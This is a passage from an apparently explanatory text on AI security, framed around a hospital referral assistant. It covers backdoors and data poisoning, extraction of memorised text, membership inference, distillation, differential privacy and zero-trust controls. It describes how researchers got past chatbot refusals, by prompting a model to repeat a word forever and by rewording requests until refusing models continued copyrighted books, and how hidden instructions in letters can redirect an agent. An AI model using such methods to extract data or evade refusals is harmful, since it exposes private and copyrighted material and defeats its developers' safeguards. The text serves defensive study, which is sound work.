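Further training on clean data sometimes helps. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. But Hu and colleagues found that clean training did almost nothing to weaken their strongest backdoor. It appeared only after the first clean stage, when the model had learned to act as an agent. Its success rate was 92.0 per cent at that point and 92.7 per cent after two further clean stages.

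The simplified assistant illustrates a possible reason. Training on clean letters doesn't reduce $v$ because those letters don't contain the phrase. If the supplier knows the phrase, it can add letters that contain it and have the right levels, and $v$ will fall. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data is more thorough, but the supplier must first find the poison and, for a large language model, pay for the whole training again.

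A barrier against harmful commands helps even when nobody has found the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the command. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than hoping for clean data. The barrier would not stop the practice owner, whose backdoor only produces a permitted urgency level.

### Learning after release

Some systems keep learning after they are sold. If the referral assistant trained every night on the levels that nurses had confirmed, the practice owner wouldn't need access to the supplier's data. He could put his phrase in one letter a day about a patient who really is urgent, let the nurses confirm level 1, and have 250 poisoned examples within a year.

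The supplier can check the new examples before training on them, limit how many come from any one practice, and test each new version on the reference set before it replaces the old one. It should also keep the old version so the hospital can go back to it. An attacker can get around the limit by sending letters in the name of many practices, and the test has the same blind spot as before.

Switching off learning altogether removes this risk, but the assistant will slowly become outdated as the hospital's patients change. This may not be enough to protect an agent. Hu and colleagues cite attacks on an agent's long-term memory and on the documents it searches, both of which can change its behaviour without changing its parameters.

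### Contamination by accident

Microsoft also points out that training data can produce something very similar to a backdoor without any attacker. Suppose a heart clinic prints the same slogan on all its letters, and most of its patients are urgent. The assistant learns to associate the slogan with level 1, in the same way as with the lakeside phrase. When the clinic opens a department for routine check-ups, the assistant puts healthy people at the front of the queue.

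Random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random label error but not small amounts of deliberately chosen error. If tired staff gave 250 of the 200,000 referrals wrong levels at random, the mistakes would push the parameters in different directions and largely cancel out.

Several defences work against both accidental and deliberate corruption. A checksum detects damaged files as well as forged ones, and records of origin would show that every letter with the slogan came from one clinic. The supplier could also strip greetings, slogans and letterheads from all referrals before training, which would remove both the clinic's slogan and the practice owner's phrase even if nobody knew that one of them was deliberate.

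## Extracting data and models through their answers

A model can retain what it learned from a few hundred letters, which is why a poisoner's backdoor works. It can also retain parts of letters that nobody planted, and someone who asks the right questions may get them out. An extraction attack needs only the model's answers, so the attacker doesn't have to hide instructions that make an agent send him files, or break into the supplier's network to steal the parameters.

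With the referral assistant, an attacker might have any of four aims.

| Aim | Example |
|---|---|
| Recovering training text or images | The assistant writes out part of a real patient's letter |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | An employer learns that the hospital treated a job applicant |
| Inferring a hidden attribute | A neighbour who knows most of a letter works out the diagnosis |
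| Copying the model's abilities | A competitor trains its own assistant on this one's answers |

### Memorisation

A model has memorised a training example if someone can recover information about that particular example from the finished model. Training encourages memorisation because the loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the next token of a training text. General knowledge of language is enough to predict much of an ordinary sentence but not a patient's telephone number, so the model can lower its loss on the number only by storing it in some form. Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises some texts and not others.

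Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens from a book and computing the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50:

$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\Pr\big(\text{token }t\mid\text{all the tokens before it}\big).$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 20 per cent, $p$ is about $10^{-35}$, so the passage will practically never come out by chance. At 90 per cent per token, $p$ is about 0.5 per cent, and an attacker would get the exact passage about once in 200 attempts. A long word-for-word match is therefore strong evidence that the model memorised the text, unless the text is predictable, like an alphabetical list of countries.

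The researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1 per cent. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. The researchers got a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter novel from it by entering only the opening words.

### Personal data from ChatGPT

For a time, commercial chatbots seemed much safer than open models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) gave the model behind ChatGPT random snippets to continue. Only 0.02 per cent of the tokens it produced belonged to a 50-token sequence copied from the web, compared with about 0.85 per cent for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

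The chat training had only hidden the memorised text. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then began producing other text, some of it copied from the training data. They compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte of training data.

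Some of the passages contained personal data, including one person's e-mail signature with contact details. Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent. They checked it by finding the same text on the public web, so all of it was already public. An attacker who extracted a patient's letter from the referral assistant would have nothing to compare it with and might not know whether the patient was real. That doubt would give the patient little protection, since 85.8 per cent of the outputs in the study that appeared to contain personal data really did.

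The researchers told OpenAI about the attack and waited 90 days before publishing. As far as they knew, it worked on no other commercial model.

### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the researchers randomly varied the spelling and word order of the request until each complied.

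These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Variations needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

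Each row is one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. The researchers mostly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most runs still recovered no more than 10 per cent. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

A famous novel probably appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while a referral letter may appear in the training data only once. The experiments with books are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would reproduce a patient's letter. They do show that memorised text remains in the model despite refusals and output filters, and that a persistent user may still be able to extract it.

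Further training can also bring out memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers trained models to expand plot summaries into the full text of novels by Haruki Murakami. The models then also reproduced text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors, including over 80 per cent of one book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that such a test must count only text the model learned before the additional training. The paper considers it very plausible that, under this condition, the method could reveal huge amounts of memorised text in leading models. A supplier that lets hospitals train its assistant further should therefore repeat its extraction tests afterwards.

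Memorisation also has legal consequences for the supplier. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, now under appeal, that both the extracted text and the memorised version inside the model can infringe copyright.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. This can be harmful even if the model reveals no text. If a supplier trained an assistant only on referral letters to an HIV clinic, an attacker who confirms that someone's letter was in the training data learns that the person was a patient there.

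The attack relies on the model having a slightly lower loss on letters it was trained on. An attacker can't identify those letters from the loss alone, because a short, routine letter has a low loss anyway. So he trains shadow models that imitate the target, some with the letter in their training data and some without, and checks which group's loss on the letter is closer to the target's.

Suppose 60 per cent of the shadow models trained with the letter have a loss below 2 on it, compared with 20 per cent of those trained without it. The target model's loss on the letter is 1.8. A loss below 2 is three times as likely if the letter was in the training data, so an attacker who started at even odds is now 75 per cent certain that it was.

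Large language models usually give a weaker signal for membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that these models learn from more data and see each text fewer times, so one text leaves less of a trace. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to 1 billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5.

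A hospital shouldn't rely too much on this result. An average over millions of web texts can hide a few that are very exposed, and an assistant trained in several passes over 200,000 letters may memorize them more thoroughly than a large model memorizes web text.

### Attribute inference

In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Suppose a man has a copy of his neighbour's referral letter with the diagnosis blacked out. He enters the text up to the gap and looks at the model's probability for each possible diagnosis. The probability for HIV is 30 per cent.

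Whether the assistant has leaked anything about the neighbour depends on what it would have answered without his letter. If a model trained on everything except that letter gives HIV 0.2 per cent, the assistant has almost certainly memorised the diagnosis. If that model also gives 30 per cent, perhaps because the letter mentions a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for HIV, the assistant has only applied general medical knowledge. Both cases harm the neighbour's privacy, but removing his letter from the training data would help only if the assistant had memorised the diagnosis.

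### Copying a model's abilities

How fast someone can copy a model depends partly on how much each answer reveals. For example, the simple model that reads 10,000 pixels of an ECG photograph multiplies each by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If it returns the exact total, an attacker can send a completely black picture, where every pixel is 0, and read off the constant. He can then send pictures with a single white pixel, each of which reveals one weight, and have the whole model after 10,001 queries.

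If a model returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", each answer contains at most one bit of information. An exact copy of a model with 10,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, would therefore take at least 160,000 queries.

Nobody copies a large language model weight by weight like this. Instead, the attacker uses distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. If $f_\theta$ is the teacher and $f_\phi$ the student, the developer searches for a $\phi$ that makes

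$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\phi(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

small. This is the ordinary training formula with the teacher's answers in place of the nurses' labels. The student can have a completely different design, and it learns only the abilities that the questions cover. Distillation is a standard method, and companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on someone else's model without permission.

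### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. They mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and tool use. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which makes useful training material. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

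Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and traces of the infrastructure behind them. It adds that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and used the accusations to argue for US limits on chip exports. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that CNN had asked the three companies for comment but included no reply from them. One critic, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale itself, according to Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'*.

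In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese labs, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The company attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar claims the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Researchers had already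 objected in July that US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 lacked evidence, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This doesn't refute the general claim. Some developers probably did collect Claude's answers on a large scale, since Anthropic can see its own traffic. It is much less certain how much those answers contributed to the developers' models, because Anthropic can't tell from its logs what a competitor did with them.

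### Removing data before training

A model can't memorise data it wasn't trained on, so the hospital should first delete names, addresses and insurance numbers from the training data. This takes little effort, and the assistant doesn't need these details to judge urgency. Deletion doesn't remove every risk, because a letter about the mayor's rare disease may identify him even without his name.

Removing duplicates should help in principle, because each extra copy of a text gives the model another chance to memorise it, but the evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues compared two pairs of open models, with one model in each pair trained on data without duplicates. In both pairs, that model produced slightly more memorised text (0.58 against 0.45 per cent of output for the smaller models, and 0.60 against 0.55 per cent for the larger ones). Removing duplicates may still protect the texts that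 had many copies, but two pairs of models are too few to tell.

### Limiting answers and watching accounts

The referral assistant needs to return only a level and a short reason. A level from 1 to 5 contains at most 2.3 bits, which is too little to reveal a training letter. The reason is riskier because it is free text. The supplier can keep it short and block any reason that repeats a long passage from the training letters, though a paraphrase would get past this filter. Withholding the model's percentages also makes membership inference and copying the model harder.

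Limits on the number of requests make extraction harder. Ahmed and colleagues asked Claude for more text 480 times to get their copy of the novel, and a supplier could notice that many requests. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers could extract further passages by starting again at later chapters.

Limits on each account only partly protect against copying. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill. Anthropic also checks new accounts more strictly and shares information with other developers and cloud providers.

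Monitoring accounts does not detect a developer who obtains a model's answers without opening an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of copying a model, to make those answers less useful as training data. This would be reckless in a medical product. If the supplier wrongly suspected a busy hospital, the hospital's nurses would get worse advice without knowing it.

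### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Training has to be partly random, so that the same data can lead to different models. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ only in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

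$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the model would probably have turned out much the same without the record. Developers also allow a tiny probability, $\delta$, that this limit fails.

The definition directly limits membership inference. With $\delta=0$, no observation can be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely with the letter as without it. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore never be more certain than

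$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

that the letter was in the training data. For $\varepsilon=1$ this is about 73 per cent, and for $\varepsilon=2$ about 88 per cent. The shadow models that made the attacker 75 per cent certain could not have come from a procedure with $\varepsilon=1$, because 60 per cent is more than 2.72 times 20 per cent.

The limit is lower for an attacker who starts out less certain. If he initially puts the chance at 1 per cent, his estimate can rise to at most 2.7 per cent for $\varepsilon=1$ and 6.9 per cent for $\varepsilon=2$. These limits hold for any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has all the model's parameters.

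To train a network this way, the program computes how each example would change the parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds together the changes from a large batch of examples, adds random noise and updates the model. The noise is large enough to obscure what one letter contributed, but the model still learns patterns that thousands of letters share.

The protection weakens when a person has several records. If the guarantee covers single letters and a patient has three in the data, the limit for all three together is $3\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=2$, an attacker could be up to 99.8 per cent certain that the patient's letters were included.

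Differential privacy doesn't prevent attribute inference from general medical knowledge, because the model would have that knowledge even if the patient's letter weren't in its training data. It also doesn't protect the model from being copied, because a competitor wants the general patterns that differentially private training preserves.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2.0$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers tested about a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even of approximate copies, while every earlier and later Gemma model they tested that was trained without differential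 privacy showed some.

The model is considerably less accurate than an ordinary one of the same size.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

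The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. That slightly overstates the result on HellaSwag, where VaultGemma did clearly worse than GPT-2. But privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which is a newer generation and was trained differently. The largest relative loss is in general knowledge, perhaps because many facts appear in only a few documents, so the noise that hides people's private details hides these facts too.

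The same effect could harm patients. If only five of the hospital's letters describe a rare heart disease, a model that can learn little from any one letter may not learn to recognise the disease.

A hospital could buy a model and apply differential privacy only while training it on its own referral letters. *VaultGemma* warns that this leaves the web text from the original training unprotected and can create a false sense of security. But the hospital's main duty is to its patients, whose letters would be protected. The hospital's small dataset is a harder problem. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average, more than twice the number of letters the hospital has. In a batch of 2,000 letters, far fewer examples share each pattern, so the same noise reduces accuracy much more.

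## How far ordinary IT security goes and what must be added

Differential privacy, adversarial training and trigger scanners change or examine the model. A hospital that buys a finished referral assistant can do little of this, though it can control the ordinary software around the model. But in 2020 the German government wrote that classical IT-security methods could not control models with millions of parameters and as many possible inputs.

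### Countless inputs, few actions

The government is right that nobody can check every input to a model. Berghoff and colleagues put the number of possible inputs at up to $2^{7680}$ even for BERT, a language model common in 2020 that reads only short texts. But many ordinary controls around the model work without anyone checking the inputs, so the government's other claim, that such controls are no use, doesn't follow.

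Suppose the hospital's software lets the assistant do only three things with a referral: fetch this patient's record, enter a level from 1 to 5 for him, or page the cardiologist on duty. With five levels to choose from, that makes seven possible actions. Let $A$ be the set of these seven, together with doing nothing, and let $g$ be the program that carries out what the model proposes. The hospital wants to be sure that

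$$g\big(f_\theta(x)\big)\in A\quad\text{for every letter }x.$$

A programmer can establish this by reading and testing $g$, which may have a few hundred lines, without looking at any letters or parameters. The assistant can't fetch a neighbour's record, whatever an attacker writes. The program should also count actions, since paging the cardiologist five hundred times would do harm that paging once doesn't.

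Ordinary controls limit what a misled model can do, but they don't make its answer right. If the model assigns level 5 to a man with a heart attack, the program will enter it, because that output is also in $A$.

Berghoff and colleagues call defences inside the AI system a last line of defence, which other measures should reinforce. The industry association Bitkom takes a similar view in its guide for companies, *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit*. It regards an AI system, apart from the data and models, as software running on infrastructure, to which proven security measures apply.

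Ordinary IT security gives a program a fixed set of rights, as few as its job requires, but this rule needs to change for language models. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends changing a model's rights according to the data it receives, which is similar to the rule that David C quotes.

### From design to retirement

The supplier makes some security decisions before it has any data. Berghoff and colleagues suggest checking whether the task can be split. One small model could process the ECG and another the letter. Smaller models are easier to analyse and monitor, and if the supplier later has to remove a patient's data, it may need to replace only one of them. Splitting the task works less well when the right level depends on the ECG and the letter together.

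During training, access control limits who may change the data, settings and parameters. It works well against an outsider who would have to break into the supplier's network, but it doesn't prevent tampering by people who need access for their work. Bitkom mentions a survey in which the poisoning cases included employees deliberately mislabeling training data. To detect this, the supplier could have a second person label a random share of the referrals and compare the results.

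The supplier should also record the training data, settings, random numbers and intermediate results so that someone else can check samples and repeat parts of the training. Berghoff and colleagues think such a check could show with high probability that nobody had poisoned the data, but only if the original source was trustworthy.

The finished model then has to reach the hospital unchanged. The supplier uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the model file, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails. Like a checksum, a signature can't show that the file was free of backdoors when the supplier signed it. Someone also has to verify that the public key belongs to the supplier.

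If researchers find a backdoor in a widely used language model, the hospital needs to know whether its assistant contains that model. The supplier's brochure probably won't mention it, but a list of the assistant's components would. Such a list helps only with faults that somebody has already found. Software companies already keep these lists, called "software bills of materials". *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a talk by a BSI expert, describes work by the G7 countries on a version for AI. They published it in May 2026, according to ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*.

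Once the assistant is running, isolation keeps it on a machine that can reach only the systems it needs. A hidden instruction to download a program then fails because there is no connection to download it over. The assistant still needs some connections to work, and an attack can come through those. Berghoff and colleagues add that ordinary attacks on the hardware or operating system can be harder to detect when they affect an AI model. If an intruder changes a few results, staff may mistake the changes for the model's ordinary errors.

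If the hospital rents the assistant from a cloud provider, the provider has to protect the parameters, but the hospital may still have to deal with attacks that arrive in its own letters. Bitkom warns that customers often can't inspect the training data and have no guarantee that the provider has secured the model against attacks. The hospital can ask the provider about C5, the BSI's catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, and its extension for AI, AIC4.

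Updating a model is harder than updating ordinary software. A programmer who corrects one line of code can usually predict fairly well what else will change, but retraining can change the model's answer to any letter, so earlier test results no longer apply. Berghoff and colleagues want developers to repeat the evaluation whenever the conditions around a model change, and they expect that repeatedly testing systems that keep learning will be expensive. The German government wanted prompt updates, but a hospital that installs a retrained model the same evening also takes a risk. It could install corrections to the surrounding software at once and switch off the affected tool until it has tested the new model.

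The log should contain the letter, the model version, its answer, every tool call and the name of whoever confirmed it. If a letter turns out to contain hidden instructions, staff can then search for similar letters and find the patients affected. They can't tell from the log why the model followed the instructions. The log is also a large new collection of patient letters, so the hospital has to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

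For recovery, the hospital needs earlier versions of the model and the waiting list, stored where the assistant can't reach them. Bitkom recommends an emergency plan that settles in advance who does what and who informs whom. Recovery can restore a deleted waiting list, but it can't undo the leak of a diagnosis. Restoring last month's model also restores any backdoor it already had.

When the hospital replaces the assistant, deleting the database of referrals isn't enough, because the model may have memorised some of them. The supplier also has to delete the model's parameters and their backups. The hospital should cancel the passwords and keys that the assistant used, or someone will still be able to search its records through a forgotten account years later. The hospital can't recall copies that someone has already made.

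### Guidance from the BSI and its partners

The BSI has covered both the model and the system around it, though in separate publications. Its *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023) is a first introduction for developers to the main attacks on machine learning and possible defences, and does not claim to be comprehensive. A French guide, ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, covers only the architecture around a language model. It excludes data quality and model performance, so a developer who read only this guide could build a well-protected system around a poor model.

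The two agencies' joint design principles for language-model systems focus on the application. They date from 11 August 2025, and ANSSI posted a notice about them in May 2026. The principles apply zero trust, which the BSI had earlier described for IT in general. Zero trust starts from the assumption that an attacker has already got in, according to *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, a notice by NKCS, Germany's coordination centre for cybersecurity.

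The BSI and ANSSI propose six principles. One of these, authentication and authorisation, requires each request to the record system to show who is asking and for which patient. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a rule that the decision about what a user may do should always lie outside the language model, as Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024) reports. If the hospital relies on a system prompt telling the model to refuse other patients' records, it leaves that decision to the only part of the system that a letter can influence.

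The hospital could restrict input by accepting letters only from registered practices, and restrict output by removing links from the assistant's answers. Sandboxing is another word for the isolation described above. The remaining principles are monitoring and control, threat intelligence (collecting information on current attacks) and awareness. For the hospital, awareness means teaching nurses that a letter can contain instructions they don't see.

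These are mostly ordinary security measures, applied to a new component. The German government's *Eckpunkte einer Zero-Trust-IT-Sicherheitsarchitektur des Bundes* discusses the same approach, zero trust, for federal IT as a whole, and refers to attacks by foreign states and the growth of mobile working. A method that didn't originate with AI is therefore useful for AI, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 2020 statement.

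The agencies acknowledge that even a system that follows every zero-trust principle may have "residual risks", according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). Kühn calls blind trust in a model's output dangerous and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice about agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, they want organisations to fit the risks of agents into their existing security model. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes their warning that lapses in managing an agent's rights can turn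 the effect of a "buggy agent from minor to catastrophic". A buggy agent can do harm without an attacker, so limiting its rights protects against both halves of the German definition, accidental bad inputs and deliberate manipulation.

### How real attackers work

Ordinary controls matter more if real attackers mostly use ordinary methods. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers rarely compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects a model's score. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after testing 100 generative AI products.

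Bitkom's guide, written after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, says that recorded attacks on AI weaknesses hardly matter compared with ordinary cyberattacks such as data leaks. According to the guide, this is because poisoning, evasion and extraction require preparation, time, access to the data or the model, and considerable expertise, while breaking into a building or a network is more conspicuous but usually takes less effort.

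A thief's choice can be written as a simple sum. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose a thief wants a famous patient's file. An e-mail that tricks a nurse into revealing her password costs €50 to prepare and works 2 per cent of the time, so each success costs €2,500 on average. An expert who tries to extract the file from the model charges €10,000 and succeeds one time in ten, which comes to €100,000 per success, so the thief will send the e-mail.

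But a forged letter containing hidden instructions might also cost €50 and work 1 per cent of the time, which comes to €5,000 per success. If the hospital introduces a second login step and the password trick then works only once in a thousand attempts, the trick's cost per success rises to €50,000 and the letter becomes the cheapest route. Bitkom's argument about expertise covers the three attacks it names but not a letter written in plain words, so it is probably weaker now than when most AI systems only classified images.

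Cases reported since then fit this picture. The e-mail in the EchoLeak demonstration contained written instructions rather than altered pixels. The campaigns that Anthropic described used fraudulent accounts and a very large number of ordinary questions. We cannot infer from these cases how common such attacks are.

Bitkom cites a survey of 139 industrial users of AI, of whom about 17 per cent (roughly 24) reported attempts to deceive or get around their systems. The researchers could identify three of these cases as evasion attacks, in recruitment and in image recognition for self-driving cars, and two as poisoning. They found no systematically higher danger in any of the industries they examined, including healthcare, but with so few identified cases they could easily have missed a real difference. Bitkom dates the study to 2023, which is too early to cover many of today's agents.

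### Attacks that nobody noticed

All such counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Ransomware is easy to notice because the attacker encrypts the victim's files and demands money to unlock them. But an attacker who tests whether a letter was in the training data sends queries that look like anyone else's. And if a backdoor puts a patient at the front of the queue, the nurse may not suspect an attack and may be pleased that the assistant took the patient seriously.

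The effect can be large. Suppose hospitals notice one hidden instruction in 20 and report one in five of those they notice. Then 300 attacks leave

$$300\times\frac1{20}\times\frac15=3$$

reports. If hospitals report most ransomware attacks, comparing the two totals would tell us more about visibility than about danger.

This is a good objection to the claim that attacks on AI are rare, but it can't support a particular higher number, because someone could use it to argue for 30 attacks or 30,000. The hospital can estimate the number by measuring what share of attacks its staff miss. Suppose testers mix 20 letters containing harmless hidden instructions with the real ones, and staff notice 12. If staff also found three real attacks in the same period, the best estimate is five in total. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to spot as the test letters, but a careful attacker's are probably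 harder.

Bitkom expects attacks on AI weaknesses to increase markedly and recommends using the current quiet period to research defences. Given the weak evidence, this seems sensible.

### Ninety-nine real alarms among ten thousand

The German government wanted developers to consider attack detection in their risk assessment. Suppose one input in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of hostile inputs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million inputs then give these results:

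| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The detector misses only one attack, but the probability that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx0.98\%.$$

As with the detector for unfamiliar referrals, most alarms are false because harmless inputs are so much more common.

The staffing needed depends on who checks the alarms. A hospital with 100 referrals a day gets about one alarm a day, which takes a few minutes to check. About once every hundred days, the alarm is real. By then the nurse has dismissed about a hundred false alarms and may dismiss this one too. A supplier that monitors 1,000 such hospitals gets about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten are real attacks. At five minutes each, checking them takes 84 hours, so the supplier needs eleven people working eight-hour shifts every day of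 the year.

Automatically blocking every suspicious letter would save staff time but reject 101 harmless letters for each hostile one. If one referral in 20 is urgent, about 500 of the 9,999 wrongly blocked letters would concern urgent patients. Blocking is worth it only if letting a hostile letter through does, on average, more than 101 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one, which is almost certainly not the case for letters about chest pain.

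When the alarm goes off, the software could respond more narrowly by taking away the assistant's tools for that letter and leaving the letter in the nurse's queue. A false alarm would then cause a little inconvenience, and a real attack could no longer make the assistant send out a file. The hospital could therefore respond this way automatically to every alarm.

A second detector could check only the letters that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. In practice, two detectors that both look for text resembling an instruction will often be wrong about the same letters. The 99 per cent figure is also unlikely to hold against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

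The number of alarms can be useful even if nobody reads most of them. If the alarms are independent, the supplier's daily total of about 1,010 would normally vary by about 32 in either direction. If someone sends 1,000 hostile letters in one day, the total almost doubles and about half of the alarms are real, but a single well-aimed letter doesn't noticeably change the total.

### A risk assessment for the referral assistant

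The hospital can't prepare equally for every risk, so it has to decide which to deal with first. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which the BSI and many other agencies signed, makes risk assessment the basis of AI security. Bitkom recommends identifying weaknesses, rating the risks, choosing measures and then checking that they work, for example by simulating attacks.

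The hospital could rate likelihood from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 4 (at least once a month), and the harm if nothing stopped it from 1 (a nuisance) to 4 (someone could die). It could then multiply the two ratings. The ratings below are invented, and another hospital might reasonably choose others.

| Threat | Likelihood × harm | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred ECG or incomplete letter leads to a wrong level | 4 × 4 = 16 | The software withholds the level and a nurse decides | Send 300 damaged referrals, none of which may get a level |
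| Hidden instructions move a patient up the queue | 3 × 3 = 9 | A nurse confirms every level | Testers who know the safeguards forge letters |
| Someone reads records with a stolen password | 3 × 3 = 9 | Second login step, and access only to the department's own patients | Try to log in with the password alone |
| A breakdown or ransomware stops the assistant | 2 × 4 = 8 | Sorting by hand, and separate backups | Switch the assistant off for a morning and restore a backup |
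| Hidden instructions send out another patient's file | 2 × 3 = 6 | The software loads one patient's file and replies only to registered practices | Replace the model with a program that tries every tool call |
| Someone alters an ECG photograph to lower the level | 1 × 4 = 4 | The practice's device sends the ECG directly, and a nurse sees the patient | Give skilled testers a copy of the model and a fixed budget |
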